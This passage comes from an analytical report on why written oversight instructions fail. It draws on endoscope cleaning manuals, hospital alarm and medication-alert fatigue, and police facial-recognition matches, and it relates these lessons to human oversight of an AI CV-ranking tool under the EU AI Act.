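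Human factors results for the original manuals showed that users frequently had difficulty understanding and following them, and so could not successfully complete reprocessing, according to the FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022). *Novel water-based automated endoscope cleaning process vs conventional manual cleaning* (van der Ploeg, Severin and colleagues, 2025) cites FDA surveillance in which people did more than 60 percent of manual cleaning tasks incorrectly. The ASCO Post's *FDA Recommendation on Duodenoscopes With Disposable Components* says that healthcare facilities could not reliably follow many of the steps. Olympus described the problem more mildly in a letter to its customers, saying that "some nurses and technicians had difficulty with the multi-step tasks".

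The samples were also more contaminated than expected. The FDA had designed the studies around an earlier contamination rate of about 0.4 percent. In the final results, between 4.1 and 6.6 percent of samples from the older models contained high-concern organisms, which are more often associated with disease. Contamination does not always lead to infection, but MedTech Dive reports that the FDA linked inadequate reprocessing to three deaths and 45 infections between mid-October 2018 and the end of March 2019.

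### Testing instructions on their users

In 2015, the FDA's advisers recommended that manufacturers do human factors testing while developing cleaning instructions. FDA guidance on medical devices and the international usability standard IEC 62366-1 describe broadly the same method.

The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. It then recruits representative users, people with the same jobs and experience as the eventual users. The FDA guidance recommends at least fifteen from each distinct group. These users receive the product, the manual and the training they would normally get, then carry out the tasks without help in a simulated workplace. Observers record errors and near misses, then ask each person what happened.

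The interviews help the manufacturer find the cause of each error. A technician who skips a channel may have misread a sentence, lost her place or failed to see the opening. Each cause needs a different fix. The manufacturer tests again after changing the product or the manual.

*Patient safety and reprocessing* (2012), a usability test of endoscope reprocessing, divided the procedure into 76 subtasks and identified five as particularly critical, including brushing the instrument channel and spotting leaks. None of the 24 participants could reprocess an endoscope correctly. Most of the problems came from poor visibility, heavy demands on memory and too little feedback on whether a step had worked. Stronger wording in the manual would not help staff see inside a channel. The participants had never done the procedure before, so their results do not show how trained staff would perform.

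The provider of a CV tool could test the rule about rejected CVs in the same way. It would recruit people from firms like those that buy the tool, give them the manual, several vacancies and a deadline, and plant strong applicants among the rejections. If they could not find the list of rejected CVs, the provider would need to change the menu. If they saw the scores too early, the software should hide the scores until later. If they read the right CVs and still missed the strong applicants, rewriting the instruction would probably achieve little.

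Such a test shows whether recruiters can follow an instruction, but not whether they will follow it when they are busy and unobserved. Ofstead's observers came closer to measuring ordinary practice, although people may take more care when they know they are being observed. Langer and colleagues' proposal to test overseers empirically would benefit from both tests of ability and observation at work.

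### Disposable parts and new manuals

In August 2019 the FDA recommended that hospitals start moving to duodenoscopes with disposable parts. A removable cap gives the brush better access to the crevices, and a disposable elevator does not need cleaning. Some newer duodenoscopes are entirely disposable. Like Article 9(5) of the AI Act, this approach gives safer design priority over information for users.

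That November, however, the FDA's advisers found too little data to say whether the new designs reduced contamination. They recommended focusing on training and oversight instead of mandates. Later results from one redesigned model supported the FDA's approach.

| Duodenoscope | Design | Samples with high-concern organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Olympus TJF-Q180V | Older, fixed cap | 4.1% (35 of 859) |
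| Pentax ED-3490TK | Older, fixed cap | 6.0% (48 of 794) |
| Olympus TJF-160F/VF | Older, fixed cap | 6.6% (56 of 850) |
| Fujifilm ED-580XT | Newer, disposable cap | 1.1% |

The new cap may not account for all of the improvement. The manufacturers also used the human factors findings to write new manuals for the redesigned models, and in further tests users had a high success rate with them. Hospitals therefore received a better design and better instructions together, so the samples cannot show how much each contributed. Fujifilm also withdrew its older model before completing the study of it, so the comparison is with other companies' duodenoscopes.

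To separate the two effects, researchers would have had to give some hospitals the new type of manual for the old duodenoscope. The FDA had good reason not to wait for such a study. An AI provider could run a similar experiment more easily and at less risk. It could give some customers only a clearer instruction and others both the instruction and a hard stop, then compare how many wrongly rejected applicants each group restored.

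### Contamination after full compliance

An endoscope can remain contaminated even when the instructions are good and the staff are careful. In a study at the Mayo Clinic, Ofstead's team watched technicians clean colonoscopes and gastroscopes, which examine the bowel and the stomach, and used a checklist to verify every step. According to Infection Control Today's *Endoscopes Still Contaminated After Cleaning, Study Shows* (2015), living microbes remained on 92 percent of the endoscopes after bedside cleaning, 46 percent after manual cleaning, 64 percent after disinfection and 9 percent after overnight storage.

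The numbers are small, and the apparent rise after disinfection is from 6 of 13 endoscopes to 7 of 11. The low figure after storage follows an extra round of disinfection. The Office of Evidence Based Practice adds that the microbes left after disinfection were few, seldom cause disease and were unlikely to harm patients. But the technicians knew that researchers were checking their work, so ordinary cleaning may well have been worse.

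A later study by Ofstead's team examined 20 endoscopes three times over seven months. Ofstead described the cleaning methods as "top-notch", yet at the last check all 20 had visible irregularities, such as fluid, discoloration or debris in the channels. Samples from 12 grew microbes (Medical Xpress, 2017). Damage gives bacteria places to hide, and according to Ferriter, hospital staff often failed to recognise it.

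Sometimes the instructions themselves omit a necessary step. Alfa explains that removing biofilm takes friction. Most manuals require staff to brush the suction and instrument channels, but only to flush the narrow air and water channels. A technician who follows such a manual perfectly may therefore leave biofilm behind.

Disposable parts have not solved the problem everywhere. At a Dutch hospital that followed the manufacturer's instructions for a Pentax model with a disposable cap, van der Ploeg and colleagues found gut or mouth bacteria in 21.6 percent of samples. This figure is not directly comparable with the FDA's because it includes mouth bacteria. Gut bacteria alone were in 14.4 percent of samples.

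The hospital then replaced manual cleaning with a machine that drives water and air through the channels for five minutes. The machine stops and displays an error if something goes wrong, such as low air pressure. Contamination fell to 16 percent, and gut bacteria to 9 percent. The fall could be due to chance, because only 100 samples came from the machine period. It may also be partly because the hospital had sent damaged duodenoscopes for repair before the change.

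One bacterium, *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, rose from 1 of 333 samples to 7 of 100. The researchers found it in the drain of the sink where staff used the machine and could not rule out splashes as the source. A hospital that tracked only completed cleaning cycles would have missed the increase.

### Olympus goes back to the manual

Olympus's redesigned duodenoscope, the TJF-Q190V, received FDA clearance in January 2020, with a disposable cap and other features that the company based on human factors studies, according to MPO's *FDA OKs Olympus TJF-Q190V Duodenoscope* (2020). Five years later, Olympus had to correct its instructions after monitoring data suggested that contamination was higher when staff began manual cleaning more than an hour after the procedure and soaked the duodenoscope first. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Duodenovideoscope* (2025) gives the cause as "Labeling design",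 which points to the written instructions rather than careless staff.

In October 2025 Olympus issued another correction, after continued reports of contaminated samples and infections. This time the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EVIS EXERA III Duodenovideoscope* (2025) lists the cause as "Device Design", although the agency can revise that finding while the recall is open. Olympus did not change the device. In a notice, Olympus (2025) required customers to take an online course and confirm that they had read and understood five documents, including a new inspection guide that recommends tenfold magnification. Olympus also recommended training at the hospital.

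The guide may help staff notice damage they would otherwise miss. But it also gives them another document to follow and another inspection to fit into the same shift, and their confirming that they understand it is weak evidence that they can carry it out. When an oversight measure fails, AI providers will also be tempted to add instructions rather than redesign the system, because a training module is usually quicker and cheaper to produce.

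Whether the device has caused deaths remains disputed. *Can Reusable Duodenoscopes Still Transmit Infections?* (Martonicz, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a patient who died in June 2023 after a procedure with a TJF-Q190V. His widow alleges that Olympus knew its endoscopes could stay contaminated even after correct cleaning, but her allegations are unproven.

The lawsuit also cites a finding that only 34.8 percent of sampled endoscopes had no detectable contamination. That figure comes from older Olympus models and sounds worse than it is, because most of the remaining samples contained only low levels of less dangerous organisms. Even when the researchers sterilised duodenoscopes with gas to check their method, only 4 of 25 samples were free of microbes, which suggests that some of the contamination came from handling or sampling.

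Olympus said that since 2024 it had received two reports of deaths and five of serious injuries from infections or contaminated samples that might be related to the duodenoscope. None contained enough information to show whether the device had contributed. The provider of a CV tool would have the same problem if an employer reported only that the tool had rejected a good applicant. To find the fault, the provider would need to know whether the recruiter had done the check, which CVs she had seen and what she had decided about each.

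## Hospital alarms and medication alerts

Technicians who clean endoscopes have to remember dozens of steps with little to prompt them. Hospital monitors and prescribing software do prompt staff, while a check could still help the patient. But most of these prompts don't need attention, and staff often respond slowly or dismiss them.

### How an alarm prompts a check

A bedside monitor receives signals from sensors on the patient, such as chest electrodes and a finger clip that measures blood oxygen. It compares each reading with an upper and a lower limit and analyses the heart rhythm. If a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds, the monitor sounds an alarm or displays a message. A nurse should then look at the patient and decide whether to start treatment, fix a loose sensor or do nothing.

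When a doctor orders a medicine, software checks it against the patient's other medicines using a database of risky combinations, such as cisapride and erythromycin. If it finds one, a drug-interaction alert interrupts the order. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert, often after choosing a reason from a list. The alert is therefore weaker than a hard stop, which the doctor cannot override.

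Alarm fatigue occurs when people exposed to many alarms that need no action respond to alarms more slowly or not at all. Habituation, which also weakens responses to browser warnings, is one likely cause. Another is distrust, since staff who have checked many false alarms expect the next one to be false too. Nurses also have a reason to delay, because every check takes them away from another patient.

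*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient's death that made the news in 2010. The monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. A federal investigation concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

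### Counting the alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. Their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

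Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems. They compared seven electrical traces of the heart with other signals, such as blood pressure, and judged 88.8 percent of the alarms false. One patient set off 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80 percent of the remaining alarms were false too. The monitor undercounted this patient's heartbeats because the signal was too weak in six of the seven traces, though it was strong enough in the other. Better software might therefore have prevented many of these alarms without any change in what the nurses did.

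An alarm can also be correct and still need no action. The team found 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, and all 12 were life-threatening. Guidelines advise against drug treatment for shorter episodes.

Published figures therefore depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Christopher Bonafide's team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia counted both invalid alarms, which misreported the patient's condition, and alarms that needed no action. They called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 24 percent of alarms were invalid, but 87 percent needed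 no action. On a general ward, the figures were 61 and 99 percent.

Even studies that report the share of "false" alarms disagree widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found 15.3 percent and another that found 43.6 percent. Differences in patients, equipment and definitions could contribute, so it would be unwise to compare two hospitals on such figures alone.

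### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

A detector can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of cases need action, and that the detector sounds for 95 percent of those cases (its sensitivity) and 10 percent of the others (its false-positive rate).

Among 10,000 cases, 100 need action, and the detector sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 990 of the other 9,900. So 95 of its 1,085 alarms, about 9 percent, are real. The share of real alarms is s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)), where s is the sensitivity, p is the share of cases that need action and f is the false-positive rate.

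| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 10 to 1 percent makes about half of the alarms real. Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent instead would barely help, because it would add only five real alarms to the same 990 false ones.

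In the table, the provider reduces false alarms without missing more real cases. Providers often can't do this, because an alarm limit that isn't triggered by harmless dips in oxygen also won't be triggered at the start of some dangerous ones. If the quieter detector's sensitivity fell to 80 percent, it would miss 20 of the 100 cases instead of 5.

That trade could still be worthwhile if staff respond according to how reliable they think the alarms are. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, cite research suggesting that nurses who believe 10 percent of alarms are real will respond to about 10 percent of them. If nurses also chose at random which alarms to answer, they would reach about 8 of the 100 patients with the original detector (9 percent of 95) and about 36 with the quieter one (45 percent of 80). Real nurses do much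 better because they don't choose at random.

For the CV-ranking tool, even a detector with many false alarms could be useful. Suppose that 8 of 400 rejected applicants deserve another look, and the provider adds a check with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. It would flag about 47 CVs, of which seven or eight would be real mistakes. A random sample of twenty rejected CVs would contain less than one mistake on average. The recruiter would find nearly all the mistakes by reading 47 CVs instead of 400, provided that she kept taking the flags seriously even though about five in six were false.

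### Whether needless alarms slow nurses down

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) tested for alarm fatigue by filming nurses at work. They placed up to six small cameras in patients' rooms and recorded 210 hours of care, covering 40 children and 36 nurses. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they measured how long a nurse took to enter or to look in through a window or door. They compared these times with how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

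| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response, intensive care | Estimated response, ward | Time until nurses had answered 75% of alarms, ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The estimated response time between the lowest and highest groups doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. But ward nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes in the highest group, compared with 9.8 minutes in the lowest. The ward's estimate rose because of alarms that went unanswered for a very long time.

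The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse whose patient sets off eighty alarms may respond slowly because she is busy, not because she has stopped paying attention. Most alarms also sent nurses a text that gave the room number and the word "monitor" but not the cause.

A larger study by the same team did not confirm the link. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the study covered 100 children and 38 nurses, and 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

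Other factors did affect response time. The median was 10.4 minutes, but nurses answered alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They took 3.5 minutes if they had only one patient and 10.6 if they had more than two. They were slower when family members were in the room, perhaps because they expected a parent to call for help.

The nurses also seem to have known which alarms were important. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that they answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which the researchers took as a sign of skill. But the definition of "actionable" may make the nurses look faster than they were. An alarm counts as actionable if a nurse arrives quickly and gives oxygen, but researchers may decide the same alarm needed no action if she arrives ten minutes later and the child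 has recovered. The sample also included only 50 actionable alarms, so it could easily have missed a rare but disastrous delay.

The larger study doesn't rule out alarm fatigue either. Nurses with at least a year's experience took 8.8 minutes to respond, twice as long as newer colleagues. The experienced nurses may have been better at recognising harmless alarms, or years of false alarms may have made them less attentive. Counting alarms over two hours would not detect fatigue that builds up over years.

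Nurses can make such judgements because they know the patient and can often see what is happening. A recruiter looking at a flagged CV from a stranger lacks this knowledge, so she would be more likely to ignore flags she should act on. An AI provider should therefore show why the software flagged a CV, for example because a career gap lowered the score.

### How often doctors override medication alerts

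Doctors override most medication alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined a year of alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts, or 92 percent.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports an even higher rate for allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 alerts in 2023. Only 9.7 percent of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs.

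More specific alerts can have much higher acceptance rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers, including ibuprofen. Clinicians at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 percent.

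Specificity is probably only part of the reason. The Sanford alert removed the risky painkiller from the order by default and offered naproxen as a suitable alternative, so clinicians had to act to keep the original drug. Chrome's redesigned warning similarly used a blue button to make the recommended choice the easy one. The alerts also covered different risks in different hospitals, so it is unclear how much specificity contributed to the gap between the 63 percent acceptance rate and the much lower rates elsewhere.

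In the Sanford data, clinicians accepted 96.1 percent of alerts for patients who had never been prescribed one of these painkillers, but only 25.1 percent for patients who had been prescribed one within about the past 13 months. Montelukast's boxed warning also had the most effect on new patients. Showing an alert only before the first prescription would lose some useful warnings but avoid many that clinicians dismiss.

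An accepted alert did not necessarily benefit the patient. Massmann and colleagues counted an alert as accepted if the clinician ordered another type of painkiller, such as an opioid, which has risks of its own. They also think some of these patients would have received an opioid anyway.

### When an override is a mistake

A high override rate can reflect poor alerts, careless doctors or both. In Medina, doctors most often justified overrides by saying they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27 percent). They gave no reason for another 13 percent. If the doctors did what they said they would, about three in five overrides followed the alert's advice. But the researchers did not examine what happened to the patients, and bosentan's safety programme showed that such declarations can be weak evidence.

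Alanazi and colleagues cite an earlier study that judged about 60 percent of overrides appropriate. If that share also held in Medina, doctors there wrongly overrode about 2,600 alerts in a year, or more than one in three. So there can be many dangerous overrides even when most are sensible. Masud and colleagues cite research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

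The Alabama data suggest that doctors barely distinguished between alerts. They overrode 98.5 percent of alerts listing a life-threatening reaction, almost the same share as for milder reactions. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often knew an alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to get past it. This is a problem for an AI provider that hopes to make a recruiter think by asking her to choose a reason for each rejection, because the log would contain a reason whether or not she had read the CV.

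Many of the Alabama alerts were probably unnecessary, though. In 70 percent of cases, the patient had already received the same drug, and in 52 percent, this had happened after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress 52 to 70 percent of the alerts. It would first need to check how patients had reacted, since a record that someone received a drug does not show that the drug was harmless.

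### Who controls the settings

Manufacturers program alarm limits into their monitors before selling them, as *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) explains. A hospital can then change many of the limits for all its patients, and nurses or doctors can change them for an individual patient. Manufacturers have reason to be cautious, because people will probably blame them more for an alarm that never sounded than for one that sounded too often.

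In San Francisco, however, the hospital had made several alarms louder than the manufacturer's settings. One was for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a heart rhythm that needs no treatment according to guidelines. The hospital had changed this alarm from a silent message to two beeps. It sounded 4,361 times in a month, and 94.8 percent of these alarms were false. The hospital had also made some alarms quieter, such as the one for three to five abnormal heartbeats in a row.

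One patient's monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour over six days, partly because of the hospital's settings and partly because no nurse adjusted them. The hospital had lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 beats a minute to 130, and turned on a beep for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. This patient had constant atrial fibrillation and a heart rate of 130 to 135. Drew and colleagues point out that a nurse could have raised the limit and silenced the beep for this patient.

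Alarm settings can be hard to change. In Philadelphia, nurses needed a doctor's order to change a limit. In Sowan, Staggers and colleagues' *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021), 30 intensive care nurses tried 40 common tasks on their hospital's monitor. There were only two tasks that all 30 nurses completed. Half could not change a lower limit for blood pressure, and 14 could not turn off the alarms for atrial fibrillation and irregular heart rate.

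The pacemaker setting in San Francisco is the closest parallel to an AI provider's written oversight measure. The manufacturer required users to turn on a mode for every patient with a pacemaker, because otherwise the monitor could misclassify the pacemaker's rhythm as a heart problem. Staff had turned it on for only 33.3 percent of these patients. The manufacturer could instead have built this step into the monitor, with a prompt about pacemakers whenever staff entered a new patient.

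The AI Act divides control in a similar way. A provider might set the threshold at which the CV tool flags a rejected applicant, but let employers change it. An employer might then raise the threshold until the tool flags almost no one, or lower it until there are so many flags that the recruiter ignores them. The instructions should therefore explain how changing the threshold affects the number of missed mistakes and false flags, and the provider could also limit the range of settings.

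### Fewer and better alarms

Fitting alarms to the patient seems to help staff respond. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) tested this with 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward. Half worked with the default settings, which produced 18 alarms, and half with settings adjusted to the patient, which removed seven alarms that needed no action. With the adjusted settings, staff answered 86.7 percent of alarms, compared with 68.9 percent under the default, and mishandled 2.6 percent of the alarms they answered, compared with 9.5 percent.

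The first of these results is less impressive than it looks. Eight alarms needed action in both versions. A nurse with the default settings could answer all eight and still score only 67 percent if she also answered four of the ten unimportant ones. The drop in errors is better evidence, but a simulation cannot show whether it would last through months of real shifts.

Delaying alarms briefly also reduces their number, because many problems correct themselves. Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which a delay before notifying staff cut false alarms by 25 to 67 percent. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found that 87 percent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of these, but it would also have delayed every serious alarm, which may be acceptable for a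 small dip in oxygen but not for a cardiac arrest.

Staff can tell which alarms are most serious if these have different sounds or colours. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and low-severity ones within 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow responses to high-severity alarms by one second, but fewer than five to slow responses to low-severity alarms by the same amount.

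These figures show that staff respond faster to alarms labelled as severe, but the departments already used the labels, so there is no comparison with response times before the labels were introduced. The labels also have to be accurate, because a provider that marks every flag as urgent will soon lose the benefit.

Hospitals can also find and fix the worst alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of about 1,500 types of alert that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Just 11 types accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff then discussed why people were ignoring the worst of them.

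The most common nuisance alert reminded staff to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99 percent of the time. The panel found that it interrupted doctors who had opened the list of these medicines before the pharmacist had finished with it. A log of overrides could identify the alert, but explaining the fault required people who knew the work.

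Rules can make a useless alert hard to remove. Eight alerts had consistently high override rates, and the panel attributed four of them to regulatory requirements, such as completing records of blood transfusions. The AI Act could have a similar effect if providers add prompts mainly to show inspectors that their systems support human oversight.

Fernandes and colleagues cite reductions in total alarms of 18.5 to 89 percent across many kinds of intervention. That range is too wide for a hospital to predict its own result from it. Because turning off every alarm would reduce the total by 100 percent, a reduction also doesn't necessarily make a ward safer.

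### Manuals and training

Training can help when it teaches staff how to prevent false alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) introduced a manual in an Iranian intensive care unit and taught it in six workshop sessions. The sessions covered skills such as preparing the skin for electrodes, replacing the electrodes daily and adjusting alarm limits.

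The researchers observed the unit for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours afterwards. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9 to 46.9 percent. Before the training, nobody had adjusted any monitors to the patient. Afterwards, 85.8 percent of alarms still came from unadjusted monitors, even though the workshops had taught nurses how to adjust them.

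The training may not explain all of the improvement. The study had no comparison unit, and true alarms rose from 141 to 262, which suggests that patients in the second period may have been more seriously ill. The second round of observation began only two weeks after staff started using the manual, so the study does not show whether the new habits lasted.

Sowan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which new default settings and standard training together were not enough to make an alarm system safe. Nurses in that study said they resorted to unsafe workarounds because the monitors were so complicated to navigate. Hospitals can train staff to use the menus but depend on the manufacturer to simplify them.

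## Facial recognition: police told to treat a match as a lead

A false face match is harder to recognize than a false patient alarm, because a nurse can usually see that the patient is fine, while a detective sees a photograph of someone who looks like the suspect. American police departments therefore tell officers to treat a match as an investigative lead, meaning a person worth looking into. Officers are supposed to find independent evidence before they arrest anyone, but many have made arrests without it.

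### How a face search works

An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with a database of mug shots or driving-licence photos, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It returns a ranked list of candidates, which can contain dozens or hundreds of faces.

At most one of these people can be the suspect. If the suspect's photo is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, but the software still returns the closest faces it has. A larger database is also more likely to contain a stranger who looks very like the suspect, and FACES, which police across Florida use, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. These points come from ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, filed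 the lawsuit for a man whom police arrested after a false match. His lawyers add that a score of 93 percent measures how close the two lists of numbers are, not the chance that the two photos show the same person.

According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), facial recognition software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. But nobody has independently tested it the way police normally use it, with blurry stills and an officer who picks one candidate from the software's list.

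### What officers are told

In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for a robbery he did not commit. The officer responsible had received a warning that the facial recognition match was an "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST". Probable cause is the level of evidence American police need to arrest someone. The ACLU of Maryland, which found this wording in court files, notes that police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. The wording could hardly be clearer, so the failure probably came after the officer had read and understood it.

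The instructions are less clear about what officers should do instead. Jacksonville Beach police, who investigated the Florida case, have a written policy that matches are "strictly investigative leads". According to the ACLU of Florida, the policy does not specify what other evidence an officer needs before holding a line-up or applying for an arrest warrant. The training materials for FACES leave users to decide whether two faces match, without giving them a procedure.

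A warning can also get lost between organisations. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that FACES runs algorithms from the company Idemia. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office operates the system, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search for a detective in Jacksonville Beach. The lawsuit alleges that the sergeant reported a "93% match on facial features" without saying that it was only a lead, how many other candidates there were, or how poor the picture was. The picture was apparently a phone photo of a computer screen showing the security footage.

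### What officers did

The Washington Post identified 75 departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of these gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. In 15 of the 23, officers arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against department policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

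These figures count departments rather than arrests, so a department that broke its rule once counts the same as one that always broke it. Departments that keep detailed records and share them may also not be typical. The investigation shows that the problem is widespread, but not how often an officer with a match skips the search for evidence.

In January 2025 the newspaper knew of eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a face match. Ordinary police work could probably have cleared most of them. By June 2026 the number of known cases was 15, according to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The table gives four examples from the two counts. The details about Robert Dillon, the plaintiff in the Florida lawsuit, are allegations.

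| Person arrested | Place and year | Evidence that police missed or disregarded |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, and the robber was not visibly pregnant |
| Jason Vernau | Miami, 2024 | Bank records would have shown that he had cashed a legitimate cheque |
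| Robert Dillon | Florida, 2024 | The suspect was a regular at a restaurant more than 300 miles from Dillon's home |

The software correctly identified Vernau as the man in the picture, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Even a perfect match shows only who is in a picture, so officers need evidence about the crime as well as a second look at the face.

Dillon's detective allegedly made one useful check, asking whether licence plate readers had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. He learned that they had not, but left this out of the warrant application. If this is true, requiring the check would not have been enough, because he made it and ignored the result.

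Courts are starting to attach consequences to ignoring the instruction. The newspaper had found four cases in Florence, Kentucky, in which police arrested people without independent corroboration, and the local prosecutor had defended officers' use of "common sense and available methods". In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a Florence detective over a 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that the detective was not automatically immune from liability at this stage, which gives other officers a personal reason to follow the instruction. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has yet to decide what he did.

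### Why a line-up does not confirm a match

In more than half of the 15 known cases, police showed a witness a photo line-up and the witness picked the wrongly matched person. A photo line-up mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. The witness's choice looks like independent evidence because the witness has not seen the software's result.

The software selects the candidate because he looks like the offender. Police then choose fillers who resemble the candidate, so the fillers will usually look less like the offender than he does. A witness who remembers the offender well may therefore pick the candidate even if he is innocent. "Of course they're going to pick him," the psychologist Gary Wells told The Washington Post.

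Suppose, using invented figures, that a face search finds the right person 30 percent of the time and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a line-up 60 percent of the time. If witnesses pick an innocent suspect only 5 percent of the time, a pick raises the probability of guilt from 30 to 84 percent. But if the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom witnesses pick 50 percent of the time, a pick raises it only to 34 percent (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.35)). A witness can therefore be sincere and confident while adding almost no information.

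Police can also influence the witness. In St. Louis, a security guard who had suffered a brain injury in an attack told officers he remembered very little about it. He first pointed to another man's photo. A detective then encouraged him to picture two of the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Christopher Gatlin, whom the software had suggested. Police had no other evidence. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, after a judge excluded the identification. Questioned in court by Gatlin's lawyer, the lead detective said he did not think this method was a reliable way to identify someone.

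### What the known cases leave out

These cases do not show how often face matches lead to wrongful arrests. Police run more than 8,000 searches a month on FACES alone, and most departments do not have to report their use of the technology. An earlier Washington Post investigation, described by Biometric Update, examined records from more than 1,000 criminal investigations and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used the software. Defendants cannot challenge a match they do not know about, and some innocent people may have pleaded guilty. Cases can also take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but the public did not learn of it until April 2026.

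Good oversight is just as hard to count. A detective who drops a candidate after checking his alibi has followed the instruction, and nobody sues over it. Police also credit facial recognition with helping to solve difficult cases, including the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, where investigators combined matches with phone location data and social media posts. The wrongful arrests show that a clear written rule can fail, but we can't tell from them whether 20 percent or 90 percent of officers follow it.

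### Whether people can check a face match

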